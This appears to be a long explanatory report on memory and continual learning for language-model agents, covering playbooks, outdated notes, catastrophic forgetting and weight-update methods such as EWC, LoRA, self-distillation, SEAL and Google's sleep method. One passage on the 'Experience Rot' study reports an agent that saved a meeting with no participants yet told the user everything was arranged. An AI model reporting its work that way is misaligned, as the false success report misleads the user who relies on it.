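Accuracy came much closer to collapsing when an agent kept adding notes without ever removing any. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an ACE agent through 1,000 training steps on a financial labelling task. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and had fallen to 6.85% by the end, when the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. In more than 90% of the final cases the agent gave no readable answer or the wrong number of labels, so it seems to have lost track of the basic instructions. The padded prompts in the experiment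 by Zhang and colleagues were more than five times as long as this playbook, yet they barely affected accuracy. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that competing advice does more harm than length alone.

ACE can also produce bad results much earlier, apparently by chance. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, used it to build three playbooks from the same tasks in different orders, for an agent that operates simulated phone apps. The agent scored 78.4 without a playbook, and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks.

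The Reflector's tags didn't reveal the problem. In another run, it wrote a rule that the agent should always give a concrete answer when it finishes a task, but many of the tasks call for an action, not an answer. With rules like this in the playbook, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It could tell that the agent had followed the rule, but not what would have happened otherwise.

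Pham and colleagues replaced this judgement with an experiment. They sorted the lessons into eight groups by topic and, on each practice task, included or left out every group at random. The effect of a group is then

average success with the group − average success without it.

The researchers kept only the groups with a positive effect. They then compared the trimmed playbooks with the complete ones and with no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and used whichever did best. Across 19 combinations of memory system, model and benchmark, this method had an average success of 66.9, against 55.5 with complete playbooks and 54.1 with none. Careful engineering can therefore repair much of the damage, but this method needs many practice tasks with a clear measure of success, and few jobs provide them.

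### When the notes are out of date

Every method described so far works best when the world stays the same. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when it changes. They gave agents a series of tasks that each required choosing the right tool, and partway through they reversed the right choice without warning. An agent with an append-only memory, which adds entries and never removes any, did well before the change. During the reversal its success rate was 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A repeat of the test with real files and programs gave almost the same result, 0.20 against 0.30.

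Their remedy is to file each entry under a topic, such as a client's currency, and to withdraw it from searches when newer evidence contradicts it. The old entry goes into an archive, so the system can still explain the March invoice. The software estimates how reliable an entry is from its successes *s* and its conflicts *f*:

reliability = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The software withdraws an entry whose reliability falls below 0.3. Under this rule alone, an entry with twenty past successes would remain after 48 conflicts, so the software also withdraws entries that have done badly in the last few attempts. With this system, the success rate during the reversal was 0.95.

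Zhou and colleagues ran the reversal tests with simple programs instead of a language model, so these numbers don't measure how a language model behaves. The programs follow what they retrieve, whereas a language model might notice that something has changed. The analysis does give a condition to check for in a real model. An agent does worse with memory than without it when the chance of retrieving an outdated entry, multiplied by the chance of following it, exceeds the benefit of the entries that are still correct.

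In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran six language models through more than 12,000 short episodes with a calendar, a task list and a mail program, and found that agents mostly don't adjust when their stored experience goes out of date. In one case, an agent had learned to list a meeting's participants under "attendees". The field's name in the calendar then changed to "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool's description but still wrote "attendees". The calendar saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was arranged.

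In a harder version, the instructions gave the range of a setting but not its meaning, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not which end is urgent. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Those with valid experience always succeeded, but those with experience made outdated by the change succeeded only 23% of the time. In a related test, having more outdated experience lowered success further, from 46% for agents that had done one task before the change to 26% for those that had done ten.

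Xu and colleagues found the same fault whether the experience was stored in the conversation, a notes file, a set of retrieved notes or a reusable script, although the fault was smaller when the experience was stored outside the conversation. Telling the agent that the service had been updated hardly helped. Telling it to check the result after every change and fix any mistake raised success from 23% to 69% in the harder version and from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete. This also more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

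Better search wouldn't stop models from relying on outdated facts. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave a model questions from LongMemEval along with exactly the passages it needed. The model still got 36 of 306 wrong, and two other models both classified 16 of those errors as reliance on an outdated fact. Human reviewers tended to attribute errors to outdated facts less often, so the true number may be lower.

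### Do stronger models keep better notes?

If poor judgement causes these faults, they may fade as models improve. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four models that worked through 400 rounds of coloured-grid puzzles. Each model had full control over its own memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
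| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 fell about half as far from their peaks as the other two, and Sonnet 5 finished above its starting score. But GPT-5.5, which had the highest score without memory, finished 10 points lower with it. The researchers conclude that greater ability moves the peak but doesn't prevent the decline. Four models are a small sample for such a general conclusion. The scores also appear to come from 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's fall from its peak would amount to six puzzles.

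A companion experiment with GPT-5.4 suggests that much of the problem comes from how the system updates its notes. When the model had to revise its lessons after every puzzle, it finished at 43.2%. When it could add and delete lessons but not edit them, it reached 64.0%. With the raw records of past puzzles and no lessons, it reached 76.6%. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found about withdrawing entries whole, a practice developers can adopt with current models. However, raw records keep growing, and after six months they are back at 20 million tokens.

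Some loss in rewriting may be sensible pruning. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studied agents that write small programs to help them through unfamiliar games. When an agent rewrote a program, the new version left out between 38% and 74% of the old one's functions, depending on the run. The agents kept the part that didn't depend on a particular level of the game. In the three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent saved each new version separately, which leaves the old one available if needed.

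A model that is better at a task isn't necessarily better at judging its own notes. In the ACE experiments by Pham and colleagues, the two larger models almost always tagged the lessons that lowered their success most as "helpful". Checking results seems to matter more. One of the six models in Xu and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked the outcome after every change it made and nearly always recovered from outdated experience, while three others never checked when the instructions were complete. Developers can train or instruct a model to check, so this fault seems fixable, though checking takes extra computing. The Slay the Spire result suggests that Fable 5 would manage its notes better than the models in these studies, but the game's rules don't change between attempts, so the result can't show whether Fable 5 would notice an outdated note.

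## Why training on new material erases old knowledge

An agent wouldn't need its notes if training could store their lessons in the model's weights, but such training risks catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights can show why.

### Forgetting in a network with two weights

Suppose a model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2.

Both weights start at 0. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's own input:

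change in w1 = learning rate × (right answer − y) × x1,

and likewise for w2 with x2.

The trainer first teaches the model to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Both inputs are 1, so the weights rise together until each reaches 0.5. The trainer then teaches the model to output −1 for (1, 0). Here x2 is 0, so w2 doesn't change, and training lowers w1 from 0.5 to −1. With weights of (−1, 0.5), the model gets the new example right, but its answer to (1, 1) is now −0.5 instead of 1.

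The model can give both correct answers, since weights of (−1, 2) give 1 for (1, 1) and −1 for (1, 0). To reach those weights, w2 had to rise to make up for the fall in w1, but an error on (1, 0) doesn't change w2 because the second input is 0. The model forgot because it was trained on the examples one after the other, and it would have learned both if it had been trained on them together.

Something similar happens in a language model. The model uses the same weights for many abilities, so training it on invoices can shift weights it also uses for chemistry. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference.

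### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy, which researchers call replay, is to keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones. In the two-weight model, the trainer could go back to (1, 1) and correct the answer completely, then do the same for (1, 0), and keep alternating.

| Rounds of replay | Weights | Answer to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 1 | (−1, 1.25) | 0.25 |
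| 2 | (−1, 1.625) | 0.625 |
| 3 | (−1, 1.8125) | 0.8125 |
| 10 | (−1, 1.9985) | 0.9985 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (−1, 2).

Replay works so well that, according to Dorovatas and colleagues, it became the dominant defence against forgetting. But Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored material grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that a modern language model goes through many rounds of training, so a developer who wants to keep both its general knowledge and its ability to follow instructions has to retrain it on material from several of those rounds.

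However, a small sample of the original training text can be enough to prevent most of the loss. Hou and colleagues describe a method that mixes this sample into the new text and raises the learning rate again when training resumes. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned the new text this way and performed almost as well as before on the original kind of material. The method suits a company that updates its model every few months with a large body of new text, but it works poorly for a single correction. "This client pays in euros" is only a few tokens long, so nearly all of the training would consist of old material.

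### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted to protect old knowledge without storing old examples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes it costly to move the weights that an earlier task depends on. When a network that has learned task A goes on to task B, training minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where the sum runs over all the weights.

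- L_B(θ) is the error on task B when the network's weights are θ.
- θ_i − θ*_i is the distance between weight i and its value at the end of task A. Because of the square, small moves cost little and large ones a lot.
- F_i is the estimated importance of weight i for task A, known as its Fisher information. It is large if a slight change in the weight would noticeably change the network's answers on task A.
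- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

The penalty acts like a spring on every weight, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

The researchers tested EWC on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the next. With EWC, it learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. The researchers also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game up to a maximum of one point for human-level play. Without the EWC penalty, the agent's total stayed below one point because it never learned to play more than one game. With the penalty, it learned several. The agent also replayed recent experience and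 had a few weights reserved for each game, so it did not rely on the penalty alone.

EWC fails on the two-weight model. Both weights matter equally to the answer for (1, 1), so both springs are equally stiff, and nothing pulls w2 away from 0.5. With λ = 1, training stops at (−0.25, 0.5). The model then outputs 0.25 instead of 1, and −0.25 instead of −1. Changing λ reduces one error only by increasing the other.

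This happens because the penalty has a term for each weight but none for pairs of weights. The complete penalty, given in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), has both. In the example, it would penalize only a change in the sum w1 + w2, and training would reach (−1, 2). Researchers usually leave out the pair terms because a network with a billion weights would need a billion times a billion of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to matter less in a large network, because such a network has so many good settings for any task that one for task B probably lies close to the one it found for task A.

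Later work supports the method but has found faults in it. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which reuses the title *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on small image tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) showed that EWC's estimates of each weight's importance can shrink to almost nothing. EWC calculates importance from the training signal, which fades as the network grows more confident in its correct answers. The weights behind its best-learned answers can therefore get the least protection. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) offers a correction that works for more kinds of task.

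### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. This is a separate problem from forgetting, since it can happen even when performance on earlier tasks doesn't matter.

One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Long training can shift the weights until the sum is negative for every example. The unit then always outputs 0, no training signal passes through it, and its weights stop changing. As more units get stuck at 0, the network has fewer left with which to learn the next task.

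In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks and found that, with standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks able to learn by adding one operation to ordinary training. It maintains a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network, and periodically gives a tiny fraction of the least useful units new random input weights. It also sets their output weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't immediately disturb the network's answers, and protects them from another reset until they have had time to become useful.

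Continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting, and it may cause some, because a unit it resets for looking idle could hold something the network rarely uses. Dohare and co-authors worked with image classifiers and simulated robots, so we can't infer from their results how soon a large language model would lose plasticity.

### Changing only a small part of a language model

Large language models forget too, but some of the loss is superficial. Hou and colleagues describe research on "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it as the old task requires. Keeping the network's lowest layers fixed during training largely prevented this.

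Many developers go further and keep all the original weights fixed. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small addition to them. It adds the product BA to a table of weights W, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. A developer can restore the old model by removing the addition. But while the addition is in place, it affects how the model processes every input, so training on invoices can still change the answer to a question about chemistry.

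Sparse memory fine-tuning is designed to make each change affect only the inputs it concerns. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in the key-value cache, but both are learned weights. For each token, the layer runs four parallel searches, finds the 32 slots whose keys match best in each search, and combines their values.

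Updating every slot that the new material reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore give each slot a score:

(share of the new material's reads that go to this slot) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)],

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that read the slot. A slot scores highly if the new material uses it a lot and ordinary text seldom does. In the main test, training changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores at each step.

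In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. Lin and colleagues then measured how well it answered general questions from another collection. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and by 71% after LoRA. With sparse memory, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned as many new facts as with the other methods. These percentages are relative to the starting score, which seems to have been only about 0.14 out of 1 for the ordinary model, so its absolute losses would be small.

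Two 2026 follow-ups by the same four researchers used a smaller model, with 500 million weights, and added memory slots after its original training. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the network with memory and reported fast learning with little forgetting. A month later, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) published a more careful comparison, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions and tested it on new ones, general trivia and predicting ordinary text.

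| Method | Medical exam | General trivia | Error in predicting text (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory caused almost no forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as it did with the other methods. That result also depended on a new rule for choosing slots. In the same design, the rule that Lin and colleagues used raised the exam score by 0.2 points. Replacing parts of the network, as in the earlier follow-up, led to a gain of about one point and much more forgetting. The results therefore support the claim that sparse memory causes little forgetting, but not the claim that it does so without reducing learning, at least in a model this small.

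### Training on the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on what the model trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in *RL's Razor*. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, to compare models that were equally good at the new task. They tested the language models on six standard benchmarks of older abilities. At the same level of skill on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly the same benchmark scores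 as before, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much of their older ability.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour no more than the task requires. They tested this idea in a small network that looks at a digit and has to name any digit that is also even, or also odd. Suppose that for a picture of an 8, the untrained network says "4" 60% of the time, "8" 30% and "7" 10%. If the trainer rewards every even answer, the 7 disappears and the others keep their proportions, at 67% and 33%. If a supervised trainer labels every such picture "8", that answer has to rise from 30% to 100%. Both networks end up with a perfect score, but the second has changed far more. A standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

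KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability).

It comes to 0.11 for the rewarded network and 1.20 for the supervised one.

In the experiment, this measure accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version with the old and new probabilities swapped accounted for 96%. The swapped version accounted for 71% in the language models. The distance the weights had moved accounted for at most 58% in the small network, even when the researchers weighted it by importance, as EWC does.

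Further tests suggest that forgetting depends mainly on where the training answers come from. A language model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, supervised training did even better than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting across several tasks and model families, and for the same reason. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), an analysis of a very simple model, describes one way other people's answers do harm. Demonstrations have a style as well as a meaning, and learning the style can disturb old answers even if every demonstration is correct.

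Models trained with reinforcement learning still forget when the tasks are harder and follow one another. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image-and-text model on five recent sets of problems in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. In the table, GRPO and GSPO are widely used reinforcement learning methods, and CPO is the researchers' own.

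| Method | Average accuracy right after each task | Average accuracy after all five | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning lost roughly half as much as supervised fine-tuning, so these results limit the finding in *RL's Razor* without overturning it. Luo and colleagues also question the proposed law, arguing that a small change in behaviour on the new task protects an old task only if the two tasks are similar.

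CPO revives the idea behind EWC by penalizing further changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left the final average at 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO alone, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many jobs provide only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which lets a model learn from examples while still training on its own answers.

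1. The model receives a question and writes its own answer.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives the same question with an expert's answer in its context window. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the first copy's answer, and each possible alternative.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's advantage comes entirely from in-context learning. On tool-use problems, the model solved 42% without an example and 100% with one. Training transfers this advantage into the weights, which makes SDFT a form of consolidation. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model's behaviour than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did.

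To test whether SDFT can teach facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. They asked the model both about the facts themselves and about things that depended on them indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
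| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

SDFT nearly matched a model given the right article in its prompt, which is impressive for a weight update. But this also means that external memory with perfect search would do slightly better on plain facts, without any training.

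With SDFT, the model also learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began. SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also requires a model with strong in-context learning. On chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. SDFT did not eliminate forgetting entirely.

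Later tests of related methods disagree. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback or a solution, to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The model's mathematics score rose to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end, close to where it began. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end. When they updated the teacher quickly, the model collapsed. With GRPO, the model improved more slowly but finished above its starting level in every category. The researchers think self-distillation did worse because it corrects every token, and so also copies the teacher's quirks many times over.

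*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found nearly the opposite with a variant of SDFT that uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher. Only this variant, out of eight methods tried on three unrelated tasks in turn, finished at or above its starting level on all three. Neither study tested the original SDFT, so the safest reading is that self-distillation can work over several tasks but is sensitive to how the teacher changes.

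### Beyond forgetting

These results weaken the case that catastrophic forgetting is a permanent barrier. Researchers now have several ways to reduce it, and the best cut the loss to a few points. But the tests on language models used fairly small models and covered only a few tasks or about a thousand facts in a row. It isn't clear that larger models will forget less. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, while *RL's Razor* cites others in which larger models were more robust.

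Eliminating forgetting completely would still not make a model learn as quickly as an employee, who needs to hear about the euros only once. A model whose weights never change forgets nothing, but it also stores nothing new in them. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, full fine-tuning needed three passes through 60,000 exam questions to gain 5.4 points. In the disaster experiment, training on the articles alone taught the model very little. The researchers first had to turn the articles into questions and answers, which made about five times as much text.

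In all of these experiments, researchers also chose what the model would learn and supplied the right answers or the rewards. On the job, a system would have to identify which remark among thousands is a lasting rule, and later recognize that the rule has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested how well methods handle such changes, using facts that differed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The self-distillation methods, which had preserved old skills well, struggled to replace outdated facts. GRPO adapted better but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. A penalty that protects everything the model learned before will also protect the euro rule when the client switches to francs in June.

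## Updating a model's weights while it is in use

To learn the euro rule by itself, an assistant that stored its experience in its weights would have to carry out five steps between one job and the next:

1. Choose what to keep. The euro rule will matter next month, but a remark about the traffic won't.
2. Turn it into a training signal, such as practice questions, rewordings or a score.
3. Change some weights, either the model's own or a small added set.
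4. Check for damage. The assistant should now invoice this client in euros, go on invoicing the others in dollars, and remember its chemistry.
5. Undo the change if the check fails, or if the manager says later that she meant another client.

Every method below leaves at least one of these steps to people, usually the choice of what to learn from.

### Temporary and attachable weights

In test-time training, a model trains briefly on the problem in front of it, answers, and then discards the new weights. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied this to ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. Their system hides one of a puzzle's examples, trains a LoRA adapter to predict it from the others, and repeats this with altered copies of the grids. Each new puzzle starts from the original weights, so the model doesn't build up skill from one puzzle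 to the next.

Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Cartridges in 2025. A Cartridge is a small key-value cache trained to stand in for the full cache of a long document. The model first writes conversations about the document, and training then adjusts the small cache until the model answers as it would with the whole document in its context window. Software can save the Cartridge, load it whenever a question about the document comes up, and remove it afterwards. The model's own weights never change, so a Cartridge has no effect once it is removed. However, the software has to find the right Cartridge for each question, which is the same search problem that external memory has, and a new edition of the document needs a new Cartridge.

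Training a separate LoRA addition for every document takes time. Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, avoids this by training a second network in advance, on many documents, to generate LoRA additions for the main model. When given a new document, the second network produces the addition without further training. This could make an update nearly as quick as reading the document, but the second network works only with the model it was trained for, and it may do badly on documents unlike those it was trained on.

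### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL (self-adapting language models), a 2025 method, automates the second step. Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model read a passage and write study material about it, such as a list of its implications. A separate copy of the model trains on each piece of material and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the copy improves, the original model receives a reward that makes it more likely to write similar material. Over many passages, the model learns to write material that is useful for training.

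SEAL works far better than training on the passage itself. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) used SEAL as a point of comparison. The untrained model answered 31.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.4% after training on the passage and 46.7% with SEAL.

The method takes a lot of computation, because each piece of study material requires training another copy of the model. It also needs questions with known answers and tasks that a system can attempt repeatedly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls work of this kind "grindable". A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a piece of software, but Amazon would block them if they practised on its checkout page. Most jobs offer each experience only once. After its initial training, SEAL can write study material for a new passage without a score, but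 then nothing measures whether the material helped.

### Parts that update at different rates

Google's researchers have gone further and redesigned the model so that it updates its weights as part of its normal operation. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard model has no components that update at an intermediate rate. Its attention mechanism updates with every token, while its feed-forward layers, which hold much of the knowledge from training, never update during use.

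Their design, called Hope, fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update on different schedules. A block adds up its error signals over a fixed number of tokens, C, and then changes its weights:

new weights = old weights − sum over the last C tokens of (learning rate × gradient).

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error. If C is 1,000 for one block and 10,000 for the next, the first block changes ten times as often as the second. The fast block learns a new fact quickly but soon overwrites it, while the slow block learns more slowly and retains facts for longer. If the fast block loses a fact, it can partly recover it from the slow one. Every token contributes to the update, so Hope has no separate step for choosing what to keep.

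Hope can also adjust its own learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies this part of Hope to image models, describes five linked memories that store the content, produce the keys and values, and control how fast the model learns and how much it retains. The unrestricted version became unstable, so the researchers had to limit the size of its steps.

Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say in *Introducing Nested Learning* that the approach is meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, but the early results were more modest. In tests of models with up to 1.3 billion weights, reported in The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, the largest Hope model averaged about 58 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 57 for Titans, Google's previous design, and 52 for a standard model. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says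 in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results don't resolve forgetting. Google largely agrees in its own follow-up, which explains that Hope postpones forgetting but has to fit new knowledge into the same number of weights, and can still lose old knowledge when all its blocks update at the same time.

### How the sleep method works

That follow-up is the "sleep" paper from June 2026, which Google Research (2026) presented on its blog in October as "the sleep framework". The model takes in text while awake, and its sleep has two stages, consolidation and dreaming.

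Consolidation happens just before a fast block is due to change, since the change could erase what the block has learned.

1. The system works out the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. It trains only this expert, until the model with the updated fast block and the new expert behaves as the model did before the update.
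3. It applies the update, puts the expert into service, and clears any experts that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

As in self-distillation, an earlier state of the model acts as the teacher. The system stores new knowledge in separate weights, so it doesn't have to overwrite the old ones. The researchers call this knowledge seeding.

The model gets no outside text while it sleeps, so the teacher writes the training examples. Behrouz and colleagues found that if the new model only learned to match the teacher's probabilities, it stored the knowledge but used it poorly. They therefore added a task in which the new model sees the beginning of one of the teacher's texts and has to continue it. Its reward is

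γ × (1 if the meaning is the same, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × (1 − edits / length of the longer text),

where γ sets the balance between meaning and wording, and "edits" is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. The wording counts only if the two texts are fairly close. Suppose the teacher wrote "this client pays in euros" and the new model writes "this client pays in francs". If each word counts as one token, the wording scores 0.8, because one word in five is wrong, but the meaning scores 0.

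In the dreaming stage, the model writes practice texts about recent material, much as in SEAL. Normally, a part of the network called a router sends each input to the experts that suit it. During dreaming, the router also picks an expert at random, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The system estimates how useful each text would be from the gradient it produces, keeps the best texts and adds a few others at random for variety. It then trains a separate copy of the model on each text and gives a reward for each one that improves its copy's performance.

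The researchers describe dreaming as improvement "without human supervision", but somebody has to supply the performance test that the reward depends on. Another possible limit is the number of extra experts, which the researchers build in advance and leave switched off until the model needs them. The fast blocks can reuse theirs after each sleep, but the slowest block has no slower one to pass its knowledge to, so it would presumably run out of extra experts if the model ran for years.

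### What the sleep experiments found

The best evidence for consolidation comes from an experiment with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not learned in training. The models studied both in turn, then translated phrases from each into English. A standard model using in-context learning lost most of what it had gained. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it had studied only one language, and versions with fewer stages did worse. Supervised fine-tuning and Cartridges each led to severe forgetting of at least one language. Two languages make a short sequence, but continual learning requires this kind of retention.

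Consolidation also helped on BABILong, a test that hides facts in very long texts. Hope's score stayed almost perfect at 10 million tokens, about half of what an employee would read in six months, while comparable models got much worse beyond a million. However, the researchers had fine-tuned Hope for this test, and it did much worse without fine-tuning.

The experiments on learning facts used passages from Wikipedia, and the model had to answer questions without seeing the passage again.

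| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, the stage that builds on SEAL. Consolidation alone added about four points. The full method beat SEAL by 2.2 points on one passage and three points on 200 passages, or about 29 of the 974 questions. The model still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions about text it had just studied. It could have done much better by keeping the passages in external memory and rereading them.

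On eight ARC puzzles with five attempts each, 32 of the 40 attempts that followed a dream succeeded (80%), compared with 29 (72.5%) for SEAL. The method also raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, but by only about one point on the 2025 contest. Without the new experts, the scores were 78.2% and 67.9%, each about a point lower than with the full method. The added capacity is the most distinctive part of the method, but it seems to matter little for mathematics. It may matter more over a long series of sleeps, which these tests didn't include.

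Sleep took four times as long as supervised fine-tuning for the same number of training steps, but supervised fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to reach the same mathematics scores. The extra time per step is therefore not a strong objection to the method.

Search Engine Journal points out that the new facts in these experiments came from documents, not conversations with users. Unlike a day of office chat, a document is already a selection of things worth knowing.

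*Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, has the same title as Google's paper and proposes a similar idea. During a sleep phase, the model goes over its recent context several times and stores it in fast-changing weights before clearing the key-value cache. Because the extra computation happens during sleep, the model can still answer quickly when awake.

### Learning from news that hasn't happened

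It is hard to test whether an update has taught a model something new. Real events soon turn up in the training data of later models, which can then answer questions about them without an update. Researchers can instead alter known facts, for example by moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, but this contradicts much else that the model has learned. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, used invented future events. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes 41 plausible events between 2030 and 2035, including a World Cup and a typhoon in Japan, along with their consequences.

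The same paper, published in September, introduced a training method called Synapse. A larger model, GPT-4.1, writes news articles about the events, then writes questions with a good and a bad answer to each. A bad answer might be outdated or invented, or it might decline to answer a question that the articles cover. Declining is the good answer when the articles don't contain the facts. The model being updated trains first on the articles, and then on the pairs of answers to make the good ones more likely. Half of the pairs cover general material, a form of replay that protects the model's older abilities.

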